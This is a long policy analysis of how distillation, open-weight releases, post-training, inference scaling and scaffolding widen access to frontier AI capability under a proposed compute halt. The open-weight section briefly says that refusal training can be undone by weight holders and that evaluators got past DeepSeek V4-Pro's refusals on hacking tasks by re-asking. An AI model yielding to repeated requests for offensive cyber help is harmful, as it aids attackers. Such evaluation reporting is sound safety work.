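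If the agencies mean the cost of developing the teacher models, the figure omits an enormous expense. But DeepSeek didn't have to pay it, and neither would another follower with access to the same models. The figure is therefore a poor guide to the cost of developing such a model without help, but a better guide to what a competent follower spends on the final run.

The missing experiments probably matter more to DeepSeek's own budget. Denain and Wu estimate that the final run took between 10% and 23% of R&D compute spending at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai. If DeepSeek's share was similar, its $5.6 million run implies a total of $24 million to $56 million, still excluding salaries. That is cheap by frontier standards, but too expensive for most people who might consider building a $5.6 million model.

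### How much distillation contributes

Measuring the effect properly would require training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data. CNAS explains that no outsider can do this for a leading Chinese model because the developer keeps its base model and training data private, the distilled data passed through many providers, and the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Estimates therefore rely on smaller experiments and judgement.

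Epoch AI guesses that distillation reduces compute several-fold, based on cases that are hard to compare. Qwen models trained on R1's traces matched models trained with several times more compute on GPQA and over a hundred times more on MATH. The Allen Institute's Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training method, so Epoch treats sixfold as an upper bound on distillation's saving. Large savings on one test are easier to get than moderate savings across everything a frontier model can do.

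Lambert estimates that the exchanges attributed to Moonshot and MiniMax totaled 150 to 400 billion tokens, which could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. At an assumed $15 per million, those tokens would have cost about $2 million to $6 million. Denain and Wu put MiniMax's R&D compute spending at $141 million, so distillation looks cheap by comparison. It also gives Chinese companies indirect use of American chips, which they can't easily buy.

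DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would come to only 2 to 4 billion tokens by the same method. Lambert thinks they would have had a negligible effect on its next model. He doubts that distillation is a crucial factor even for the others.

A developer at Zyphra, an AI company that also distils other companies' models, goes further in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), arguing that distilled data mostly gives a model its initial grasp of a task, while the large gains come from reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts. DeepSeek showed in its R1 paper that it could train a reasoning model without reasoning traces from other models, though the result was less efficient and somewhat odd. If American companies cut off access, Chinese companies could instead pay Chinese experts to write the data, which they now get from models because it is cheaper.

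CNAS infers a larger effect from the companies' behaviour, since capable firms in a competitive market would be unlikely to put so much effort into distillation if it weren't worthwhile. It also notes that China's industry for expert-written data is relatively underdeveloped, which suggests that developers get this data elsewhere. These are good reasons to think that distillation saves money, but they are much weaker evidence of how far behind the companies would be without it.

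American officials are more confident. One told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, also crediting engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

The size of the gap can't settle this. SCSP's chart of Epoch's general capability index shows the American lead shrinking from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then growing to about 9 by November 2025. The lead tripled in a year when, according to the agencies, Chinese companies were distilling heavily. Distillation may have kept the lead from growing more, but it wasn't enough to stop it from growing.

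### Can a student pass its teacher?

A White House memorandum of April 2026 claimed that models built through unauthorised distillation don't match the full performance of the original. This is usually true of student models trained only to imitate, like the Qwen models in the table above, but developers rarely rely on imitation alone.

After fine-tuning a student on a teacher's answers, developers can train it further on problems whose solutions a program can check. The reward depends on whether the solution works, so the student can find methods that its teacher never used. A student can also learn from several teachers. According to Hugging Face, DeepSeek trained separate expert versions of its V4 model for different subjects and then distilled them into one. The experts in such schemes are usually the same size as the student, which can end up better overall than any of them.

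Lambert's example is Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, which at one point outperformed the larger Claude Opus. He attributes much of this to distillation from internal versions of Opus. Those versions may have been better than the released Opus, so the example is weaker evidence than it seems. In *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, Lebovic (2026) disputes the memorandum directly and offers the cybersecurity skills of Z.ai's GLM-5.1 as a counterexample.

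So a student model can outperform its teacher, at least in some areas, but it has to learn something the teacher didn't supply. The developer usually has to do its own reinforcement learning, which takes compute, practice problems and engineering. Lambert has also found that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, and that some teachers' outputs make a student worse. He expects distillation to matter less as reinforcement learning accounts for more of a model's final performance.

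Distillation mostly helps developers follow the frontier, because a model has to exist before anyone can copy it, and the leaders keep improving while followers collect data and train. All six companies in the advisory already developed their own models. There is no sign that distillation has turned a small newcomer into a frontier developer.

Distillation probably increases the number of close followers. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argues that independent companies need it more than the technology giants, which have plenty of data from their other businesses. Once one Chinese company has trained a model on an American model's outputs and published the weights, others can distil from the Chinese model without access to the American one.

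### Can companies prevent it?

American companies can defend themselves by verifying customers' identities, looking for coordinated accounts that send masses of similar prompts, and sharing what they find with each other. Many also hide their models' reasoning traces. The agencies recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, and Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) adds that providers can switch suspects to a weaker model without telling them.

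Anthropic gives no figures for how well its defences work, and the indirect evidence is discouraging. ASIS International reports that a House committee found Chinese firms kept their access through intermediaries after American companies tightened their controls. The largest campaign in Anthropic's figures, which it attributes to Alibaba, began in April 2026, two months after Anthropic described its new defences. Better detection may explain part of the increase in recorded size.

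Hiding a model's reasoning traces only partly prevents others from training on its reasoning, since Anthropic says DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers. Cloud companies that resell models promise their customers privacy, which can prevent the developer from seeing suspicious traffic. A provider that degrades its answers to hinder copying will sometimes degrade them for honest customers.

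Lambert considers it almost impossible to stop distillation while companies sell general access to their best models. They could withhold those models or limit them to selected customers, as Anthropic initially did with its Mythos model. But they earn a great deal from selling general access, so he doesn't expect the leading companies to stop soon.

### Distillation during a halt

Under a halt, developers behind the frontier could still train on the outputs of the best existing models, which MIRI's draft would leave in use, but they would get no stronger models to learn from. Distillation would narrow the gap for a while, then help less as the student models approached their teachers. Further progress would have to come from other sources, such as reinforcement learning or better algorithms.

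Inspectors would have little chance of noticing the distillation itself. Epoch AI reports that around 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so a 32-billion-parameter student model would need about 8 × 10^20 FLOP. That is less than a tenth of MIRI's monitoring threshold, and 16 H100s could finish the training in about half a day. Training the same model on 400 billion tokens, the top of Lambert's estimate for Moonshot and MiniMax together, would still take less than 10^23 FLOP, MIRI's cap on further training of an existing model.

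Governments would have a better chance of limiting this training by regulating the companies that host the teacher models. They could require those companies to check their customers and limit bulk use, which would be easier if the companies were no longer competing to release new models. This wouldn't work for teacher models whose weights are already public.

The total saving is also limited. If distillation cut the compute needed for a broad set of capabilities fivefold, capabilities that first took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about as much as Grok 4, would still need 10^26, a hundred times MIRI's cap on new training. They would fit under the cap about a year and a half sooner if the compute needed otherwise fell threefold a year, and about eight months sooner if it fell tenfold a year. For a narrow skill the saving could be far larger, so a halt would do much less to keep followers from copying a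 single dangerous ability than to keep them from matching a frontier model in general.

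## Open-weight releases and how far they trail the frontier

An open-weight release gives away the whole model, whereas distillation passes on only part of a stronger model's ability. Anyone can download DeepSeek's V3 for free and get the results of its $5.6 million training run and of the research behind it.

### What a release transfers

A developer who releases an open-weight model posts its weights online with enough code to run them. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, points out that this doesn't necessarily include the training data or an unrestricted right to modify and redistribute the model. Developers usually also keep their training code and records of what they tried and abandoned. With access to chips, the recipient can run the model and train it further, but couldn't rebuild it from scratch without repeating much of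 the original work.

The weights are still more useful to a follower than a paid account. The follower can distil from the model's full output probabilities instead of just its text, and no provider can cut off its access.

The same independence makes a release irreversible. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users, repair weak safeguards and withdraw the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that a developer permanently loses these options once it publishes the weights, because copies then sit on private machines that nobody monitors. Developers can still train a model to refuse harmful requests, but people who hold the weights can often easily undo that training. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past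 the refusals by asking again a few times.

### What it takes to run one

A leading open model's weights take up a terabyte. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding the weights takes at least thirteen H100s, or in practice two standard servers with eight each. MIRI's draft would not require a cluster of that size to be registered, so a small company could run one of the best open models on about $500,000 of hardware without coming to the inspectors' attention.

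Other models need much less hardware. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) gives Meta's Muse Glimmer as an example of a model small enough for a personal device. Most people who want a large model don't need to own the hardware, because other companies host these models. *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (Manhattan Institute, 2026) lists hosts ranging from Amazon and Microsoft to specialist firms such as Together AI. AISI estimates that a long simulated cyberattack using 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

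### The leading open models

Nearly all of the strongest open models are Chinese. On 27 October 2026, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 led the models with published weights on the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher, but Moonshot had not yet published its weights. Hedlin's list of capable open models also includes the earlier Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8.

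American companies also release open-weight models, but not their best ones. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b came out in August 2025, eleven days after an open Qwen model that scores about five points higher on Epoch AI's general capability index. The Manhattan Institute complains that American releases are one-offs that other developers can't plan around, and that the leading companies keep even their old models closed, partly because they fear distillation.

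### Measuring the lag

Researchers measure how far an open model trails by finding the first closed model that reached the same score and counting the months between the two releases. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scores 151.6 on Epoch's index. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scores 153.5, came out five months earlier.

Epoch found that open-weight models trailed the frontier by an average of about three months from January 2023 to October 2025, and by four months since January 2026. That difference is too small to show a trend because the scores are uncertain. Epoch's interval for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148 to 159. This range extends from a little below the score of GPT-5, which was more than eight months old when Kimi K2.6 was released, to that of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released three days after Kimi K2.6.

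AISI measured the lag on cyber skills by giving models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and by putting them in simulated company networks to see how far they could carry an attack on their own. One of these networks has about 20 machines and takes 32 steps to compromise fully. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to do it.

| Measurement | Open model | Lag behind closed models |
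|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general index | average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, short cyber tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
| AISI, simulated network attack | GLM-5.2 | just under 7 months |
| AISI, simulated network attack | DeepSeek V4-Pro | more than 7 months |
| Epoch AI, cyber index | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI, judging furniture assembly from photographs | best open models | about 7 months |

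AISI puts the overall lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for open models released between January and September 2025. The range fits GLM-5.2 well but understates the lag for V4-Pro, which did worse in the simulated network than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model that came out seven months earlier and was behind the cyber frontier even then. AISI gives the network results less weight because it has few such networks.

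The lag was once much longer. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that open developers needed more than a year to match GPT-4 on WeirdML, an independent machine-learning benchmark. DeepSeek-R1 came out only four months after OpenAI's first reasoning model, though it didn't fully catch up.

### Why the estimates disagree

*How far behind are open models* compared public and private benchmarks and found that the public ones understate the gap between open models and the frontier by almost a factor of two. If that correction applied to Epoch's general index, the four-month lag would become seven or eight months, close to what Epoch found on cyber skills and furniture. The correction is rough, since the index already includes some private tests.

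Private tests can instead underestimate open models. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies that promise not to store the data, and some of these hosts may run the models badly. AISI also used outside hosts and made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it thinks it slightly underestimated them.

All these comparisons use release dates. A closed developer may have had its model for months before releasing it, or may never offer it to the general public, as with Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Open-weight models therefore trail the leaders' in-house models by more than the published figures.

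### Months and points

A lag in months measures how long ago the leaders were where the open developers are now, while a gap in points measures how much the leaders have gained since then. If the leaders' progress speeds up, the gap in points widens even if the lag in months stays the same.

yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, gives an example from June 2026. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, matching a version of GPT-5 released only 3.4 months earlier. By then, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5, which scored 60. A reader who saw only the months would think the open developers had nearly caught up, and one who saw only the points would think they were falling behind.

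Gaps in points also depend on the tests. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced several benchmarks in its index, so that 60% of the score came from tests with private questions or answers. The gap between closed and open models grew from 3 points to 12, although the models hadn't changed. Private questions probably explain part of the increase, but the company also chose harder tests. Similarly, Epoch put its earlier average gap at about 7 points, roughly the distance from o3 to GPT-5, and its later one at 8. In the current edition of its index, o3 and GPT-5 are less than 3 points apart, so the two averages can't be compared.

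Governments can estimate how long they have from the lag in months. Recent lags suggest that if a leading company released a dangerous model tomorrow, a comparable model could be available for download within about half a year. AISI warns against relying on this estimate, because the open models in its comparison had only matched closed models from before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in cyber ability it had seen. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports a later British and American evaluation, which found that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 at offensive cyber tasks but was still far behind the best American models.

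### China's new rules

China could end much of this supply, and in October 2026 it took a step that would make this easier. Its commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the list of exports that the state bans or licenses. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), an exporter would need a licence for the weights, source code or architecture of any model that meets one of three conditions:

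- training took at least 10^26 FLOP;
- the model has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks in the global top ten in certain capabilities.

China's draft export controls on AI technology are lenient towards open releases. They exempt technology that is already public, and the government may grant automatic licences for open-sourcing. Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* quotes a ministry spokesperson who presented the rules as support for open-source development. The compute threshold is about 17 times what Epoch estimates Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5, so the ranking condition seems more likely than the threshold to apply to a leading open model.

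The exemption can only help after publication, though, so a government that wanted to stop a release would have to act beforehand. Since 16 October it has had a way to find out in time, because exporters must register before they transfer any of the listed technologies. Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), a Chinese law firm's guide to the rules, counts licensing a model's weights to foreigners as such a transfer. The firm warns that the promised easing for open source is not yet in force. DeepSeek and MiniMax registered within a week and went ahead with their open releases, according to a state media account cited in IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*.

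Consultation closed on 15 November. Five days later, Akin described the scope of the controls as unsettled. In August, Webster (2026) had argued in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing wanted both openness and control and hadn't decided how to balance them. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, reads the draft as showing that Beijing can cut off open-weight releases, not that it has decided to.

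Some Chinese companies have become more cautious about what they release. Alibaba unveiled its newest Qwen flagship without publishing the weights, according to Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* (November 2026). Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive cyber abilities of their latest models before release, and Z.ai carried out security reviews before publishing GLM-5.3. An AI safety specialist told Ding and Anderson that leaving hacking material out of the training data reduces the risk, but no method removes it completely.

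### If the leading developers stopped publishing

Many later entrants start from someone else's weights. The Manhattan Institute says developers who want a model they can modify and run themselves increasingly begin with Qwen or DeepSeek. As a remedy, it proposes giving American companies permission under antitrust law to cooperate on security in exchange for publishing capable models on a predictable schedule, once independent evaluators have approved them.

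If only the American companies stopped publishing, little would change, because the best open models come from China. If the Chinese companies stopped, entrants would have to use weaker American models or the last weights the Chinese companies released. Those weights would remain in circulation, so the number of people with today's capabilities wouldn't fall, but more advanced capabilities would become harder to get.

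A halt would have to bind all the leading developers, because a single company that publishes the weights of a near-frontier model makes that model available to everyone. In November 2026, while Alibaba's flagship model was still closed, Baidu published the weights of a new lower-cost model.

Even a complete stop to open-weight releases would only delay entrants who can afford to train their own models. Kimi K2.5 took an estimated 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP. If the compute needed to match it fell tenfold a year, an entrant could do so within MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP after about nine months. At the threefold rate, it would take about a year and a half. Those rates partly reflect what followers learn from published models, so the wait would probably be longer if nobody published any.

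### More users or more frontier developers?

Open-weight releases let more people use a strong model, but it is less clear whether they also let more people train models at the frontier.

One argument that open-weight releases help new entrants is that a company starting with good weights can put its money into improving the model instead of spending millions on pre-training and the experiments that come before it. Open developers have also achieved a lot with little compute. Kimi K2.5 scores slightly higher on Epoch's index than xAI's Grok 4, which came out six and a half months earlier and used about 86 times as much training compute, although Epoch calls its estimate of Grok 4's compute speculative.

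Moonshot had its own staff, chips and data, so Kimi K2.5 is mainly evidence that a capable follower can train cheaply. It doesn't show that a newcomer could do the same by downloading Kimi K2.5. The newcomer would start several months behind the leaders and would still need its own training data and a great deal of compute to overtake them. No company appears to have reached the frontier by building on a downloaded model. The open developers closest to the frontier train their own models and are still months behind.

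The argument that releases mainly create users is therefore stronger at the frontier. Below it, releases also create developers, because a company that could not have pre-trained Kimi K2.5 can modify it and sell the result. A halt that only forbids training runs above 10^27 FLOP has little need to cover these companies, since downloading a model doesn't give them the chips for such a run. A halt meant to keep most people from getting the abilities of today's best open models would be too late.

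## Capability gained after the main training run

A cap on training compute mainly controls how models are made, but people can improve a model in three ways after its main training run. Post-training changes the model's weights. Inference scaling lets the model compute for longer on each question, without changing the weights. Scaffolding connects the model to software, such as a memory, a search tool or a program that divides a task among several copies of the model.

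### What these techniques were worth in 2023

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) compares techniques applied after the main training run by converting their benefits into training compute. If a technique lifts a model trained with 10^24 FLOP to the score of an unassisted model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, its compute-equivalent gain is five. The paper includes no new experiments and relies on published results, which often gave only a lower bound on the gain.

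| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-off cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a model to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | over 20 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates | about 0.1% | unchanged |
| Prompting it to reason step by step | over 9 on many tests | none | 10 times higher |
| Having a second model pick the best of 100 answers | over 26 on a mathematics test | about 0.05% | 200 times higher |
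| Having copies share out a task, keep notes and learn from mistakes | over 10 on a programming test | none | about 80 times higher |
| Training on instructions and human ratings | over 3,900 on following instructions, none on many language tests | about 0.3% | unchanged |

Most of the techniques had a gain above 5, and fine-tuning usually cost less than 1% as much as the original training. But the gains were often narrow, as the last row shows, whereas more pre-training tends to improve a model at everything. Developers have since built many of these techniques into their products. A reasoning model already works step by step, so asking it to do so helps much less than it did in 2023.

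### Post-training

The biggest change since 2023 is the use of reinforcement learning to train reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates the gain by comparing OpenAI's o1 with GPT-4o, the model that o1 was probably built on. Epoch fitted a curve relating pre-training compute to test scores for OpenAI's models, and used it to estimate how much compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. On graduate-level science questions, it would have needed about nine times as much. Other pairs of models from OpenAI and Anthropic gave multiples between 1 and 100, with a central estimate of about 10, although the reasoning versions probably took less than 20% more compute to train.

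Some of this gain comes from longer answers. Epoch could separate the effects of training and longer thinking because users can switch off extended thinking in Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The two contributed about equally, so a tenfold gain would be roughly a threefold gain from each, multiplied together. *Evidence that recent AI gains are mostly from inference* attributes more of the gain to longer thinking, arguing that reinforcement learning mainly teaches models to make good use of long answers, which someone has to pay for every time. About a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch examined showed no improvement, and the gains were largest in mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check.

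Post-training also explains why GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, the larger model OpenAI had released a few months earlier. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) gives the example of a developer spending $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training, roughly the 100-to-1 ratio that used to be typical. With new post-training methods, the same $2 million could produce an equally good model from only $20 million of pre-training. OpenAI therefore concentrated on post-training a smaller model, which beat GPT-4.5 at programming and search.

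Epoch thinks OpenAI didn't give GPT-4.5 the same post-training because it lacked the time. Experiments on a large model are slow and expensive, good practice problems take months to prepare, and competitors were catching up. The saving applies only to the final training run. Epoch put OpenAI's projected spending on all R&D compute in 2025 at about $9 billion, nearly double the year before, so a smaller company might not have been able to develop GPT-5. But a regulator who ranked models by training FLOP would have put GPT-5 below GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5 was more capable.

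Epoch expected this to be temporary, because post-training was growing so fast that it would soon account for much of the total. OpenAI credits GPT-6 Astra, its 2026 flagship, to work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment together, which doesn't show whether the forecast was right.

### More computation for each question

A model can use extra inference compute to reason longer or to make many attempts, from which a program or another model picks the best. A training cap doesn't cover this compute, because using it doesn't change the model's weights.

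*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026), a study for a MIRI fellowship, measured how far inference compute can replace training compute. To score 70% on a test of graduate-level science questions, models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,000 tokens in total, while models trained with about 10^24 needed 1.6 million. The study reports the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or 25-fold, although the token counts differ only 14-fold. At least on this test, a developer who stayed within MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP could therefore match a model trained with about ten times as much compute by using 14 to 25 times as many tokens.

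Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, considers a much bigger jump, in which a model trained with 10^24 FLOP uses 10,000 times as much inference compute and performs like one trained with 10^27. Ruiloba Portilla's data make that look unlikely with current methods. In every period the study covers, scores levelled off after a certain number of tokens, and models with more training compute stayed ahead at any number of tokens. But on most tests, newer models kept improving for longer before levelling off. The study also leaves out repeated attempts, and its data come mostly from science and mathematics tests.

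Longer thinking seems to help small models least on hard tasks. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b would fit within MIRI's cap, while gpt-oss-120b took nine times as much compute to train. On a hard test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much from each additional token. The smaller model gained more than the larger one only on an easier test. If dangerous tasks are long and difficult, as AI research is, a small model that thinks for a long time may be a poor substitute for a big one.

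Ord's other concern is that developers could use the longer answers as training data. DeepMind did something similar with AlphaGo Zero, its system for playing the board game Go. A network suggested moves, a search program used it thousands of times to look ahead and find better ones, and DeepMind then trained the network to choose those better moves unaided. After many repetitions, the network could play at a professional level even without the search. Ord doesn't know whether the method would work for language models and notes that nobody has shown it working well. If the method did work, a law that counted only the final training run would miss most of the compute.

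### Scaffolding

A harness is the software that connects a model to a task. It shows the model what is happening, carries out the actions the model chooses, and determines how much the model remembers. Changing the harness can have a very large effect, as GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 showed in September 2026. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games in which players have to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. The score depends on how few actions a player takes compared with people.

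ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results with two harnesses. The standard one is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The other uses OpenAI's own system for managing context, the material a model has in view. This system preserves the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and summarises the conversation when it gets too long.

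| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's context management |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,000) | 98.6% ($17,000) |
| High | 54.8% ($41,000) | 99.9% ($19,000) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,000) | 98.0% ($21,000) |
| None | 35.2% ($50,000) | 96.7% ($23,000) |

The best score rose from 62.7% to 99.9% with the same weights, and the higher-scoring run cost less. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning in OpenAI's harness than with maximum reasoning in the standard one. Better memory therefore raised the score more here than longer reasoning did.

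OpenAI had found the same effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness threw away the model's private reasoning after each action, so the model had to work out the game again on every move. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the history raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced only a sixth as much output.

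OpenAI trains its models to work with these features, so the standard harness arguably handicaps the models. Much of the 37-point difference may therefore reflect ability that Astra already had, not ability the software added. This hardly matters for a halt, because either way an evaluator who used only the standard harness would have badly underestimated what Astra's users could do with it.

Outsiders may be able to get similar gains. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims that an open-source harness raised Claude Opus 5's score from the official 30.16% to almost 100%. The vendor is describing its own product, and the two scores may not be comparable. Models can also write some of the scaffolding themselves. When ARC Prize tested Astra in a third harness that let it run code, the model wrote a maze solver for one game, then added programs to handle fights and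 moving guards.

### What the proposed limits would miss

MIRI's separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training would stop reinforcement learning on the scale that leading companies now use. Ord puts the post-training of xAI's Grok 4 at about 10^26 FLOP, a thousand times the limit. But most of the fine-tuning that Davidson and colleagues surveyed would be legal on a 10^25 FLOP model, because it used no more than 1% of the original training compute, which for that model is 10^23 FLOP. MIRI would also have inspectors check that monitored runs use only algorithms that existed before the agreement. They could catch a new post-training method in a run above 10^22 FLOP, but they would not check smaller runs. Neither rule covers inference or scaffolding.

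Ord suggests a lower threshold for models whose post-training prepares them to use a lot of inference compute. This would cover small reasoning models, though regulators would have to decide which post-training counts. It would still miss ordinary models that someone puts in a better harness.

Governments could instead judge models by what they can do when testers give them plenty of inference compute, and the EU's code of practice for AI developers already requires companies to account for inference. However, Caparelli Piochi warns in *The Inference Gap* that tests with a fixed inference budget miss abilities that appear when users later spend more. Tests can also miss abilities that emerge later with better harnesses. Davidson and colleagues recommend a "safety buffer", with protections applied before a model reaches a level known to be dangerous. In a halt, such a buffer would mean a lower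 cap on training, so there would be more developers to watch.

Monitoring inference directly would cover more, but the tools aren't ready. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, assesses three that are relevant here:

- Cloud companies' billing records already show how many chips a customer uses and for how long. They don't cover chips that people own themselves, and a customer can split the work among several companies.
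- Software can recognise AI training from its use of power and networks with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against people trying to hide. It also distinguishes training from other work, which is little help in telling a dangerous use of a model from a harmless one.
- Meters built into chips could count every operation, whether for training or inference. Developing them would take between 18 months and four years, and getting them into enough chips would take another four.

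Even perfect measurement of computation would not detect improvements in scaffolding. On the games Astra solved with both harnesses, it used about half as many tokens with the better one, so an inspector looking for heavy computation would have found less of it in the more capable system.

### A few copies or thousands

Supporters of compute limits can reply that the most powerful uses of these methods still need a great many chips. This argument is most convincing for reinforcement learning. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* estimates that a developer needs 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the improvement from 100 times as much inference. Companies could make such increases only because they started from very little. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* projected that reasoning training would reach the size of the largest training runs, perhaps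 within a year, and then grow only about fourfold annually. A company that wants to lead through reinforcement learning will therefore need a cluster like those of today's leaders.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the data behind Ord's estimate are limited and that the cost of reaching a given capability falls fast. A method that needs a huge cluster at first may soon work without one.

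The number of chips needed for inference depends on how much work somebody wants done. Suppose a model has a terabyte of weights, like the leading open models, and uses 37 billion parameters for each token, like DeepSeek-R1. It performs about two operations per parameter, or 7.4 × 10^10 FLOP per token. A copy that writes 100 tokens a second needs 7.4 × 10^12 FLOP per second. If an H100 runs at a tenth of its rated speed while generating text, it provides enough compute for about 13 copies. In practice, the weights alone take up 16 H100s, so that is the minimum number of chips.

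The last column of the table shows how many chips it would take to finish the same number of tasks per day if each task needed 100 times as many tokens.

| Copies working at once | H100s for ordinary answers | H100s with 100 times as much thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16 | 74 |
| 1,000 | 74 | 7,400 |
| 10,000 | 740 | 74,000 |

At 2025 prices, 16 H100s cost about $500,000 and 74,000 cost about $2.3 billion. Few organisations could buy the cluster needed to replace a large research staff with models that think for a long time. Getting help with ten hard problems takes 74 chips, or 16 if the user can wait almost five times as long. Ord makes the same distinction for stolen weights, arguing that heavy inference makes them less useful to a thief who wants to run a business but more useful to one who only needs a few answers about a chemical or biological weapon.

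Large-scale use may also be harder to find than a training run of the same size. Ord notes that inference doesn't have to happen in one place, so the owner of 7,400 chips could spread them over many ordinary data centers. Much of reinforcement learning is generating attempts, so a developer could probably spread out part of that work too. The chips would still appear in sales and rental records, but inspectors couldn't count on finding them all in one large building.

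### Which route adds the most people

Large-scale reinforcement learning adds the fewest actors that a halt would have to bind, because it takes a budget close to that of the leading companies. Cheap fine-tuning is open to anyone with a copy of the weights and a few servers, including many companies and universities now that strong models can be downloaded. Anyone who can pay for it can have a model think for longer, though this can be expensive for hard problems.

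Scaffolding adds the most actors, because it takes only programming skill and an account with a company that hosts a model. Davidson and colleagues found that many enhancements work only once a model is large enough, so better scaffolding is unlikely to turn a weak model into a frontier one. But it can let thousands of people draw out abilities that a strong model's developer never tested for. A limit on training can't bind those people. To stop them, a government would have to control who may use strong models, and it would probably be too late to do that for models with published weights.

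## How many developers can reach the frontier and how fast the number grows

As training has become cheaper and knowledge has spread, the number of developers that can build models at a fixed level of capability has risen quickly. But the number close behind the leaders has changed little since the end of 2024, because the frontier keeps advancing.

### Forecasting the number of models

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models will exceed various compute thresholds by the end of 2028. They start from 296 models that Epoch AI lists as notable, released between 2017 and 2023, and work in three steps:

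1. They project the total compute used for AI, which they expect to grow about 4.1-fold a year. This is an average of two estimates, 3.4-fold and 6.3-fold, with three times as much weight on the lower one.
2. They assign 40% of this compute to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to research experiments and to running models.
3. They divide the training compute among models of different sizes. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest run used about 90% of it, and models in the next factor of ten used about 9%. They assume that later years will look similar.

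They also have to assume what share of the training compute the largest run uses, and mostly consider values between 5% and 50%. The table gives the median of 1,000 simulations, with the 90% interval in brackets.

| Models | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP, running total | 23 (18–27) | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26 FLOP, running total | 0 | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
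| Above 10^27 FLOP, running total | 0 | 0 | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run, new that year | 31 (23–39) | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |

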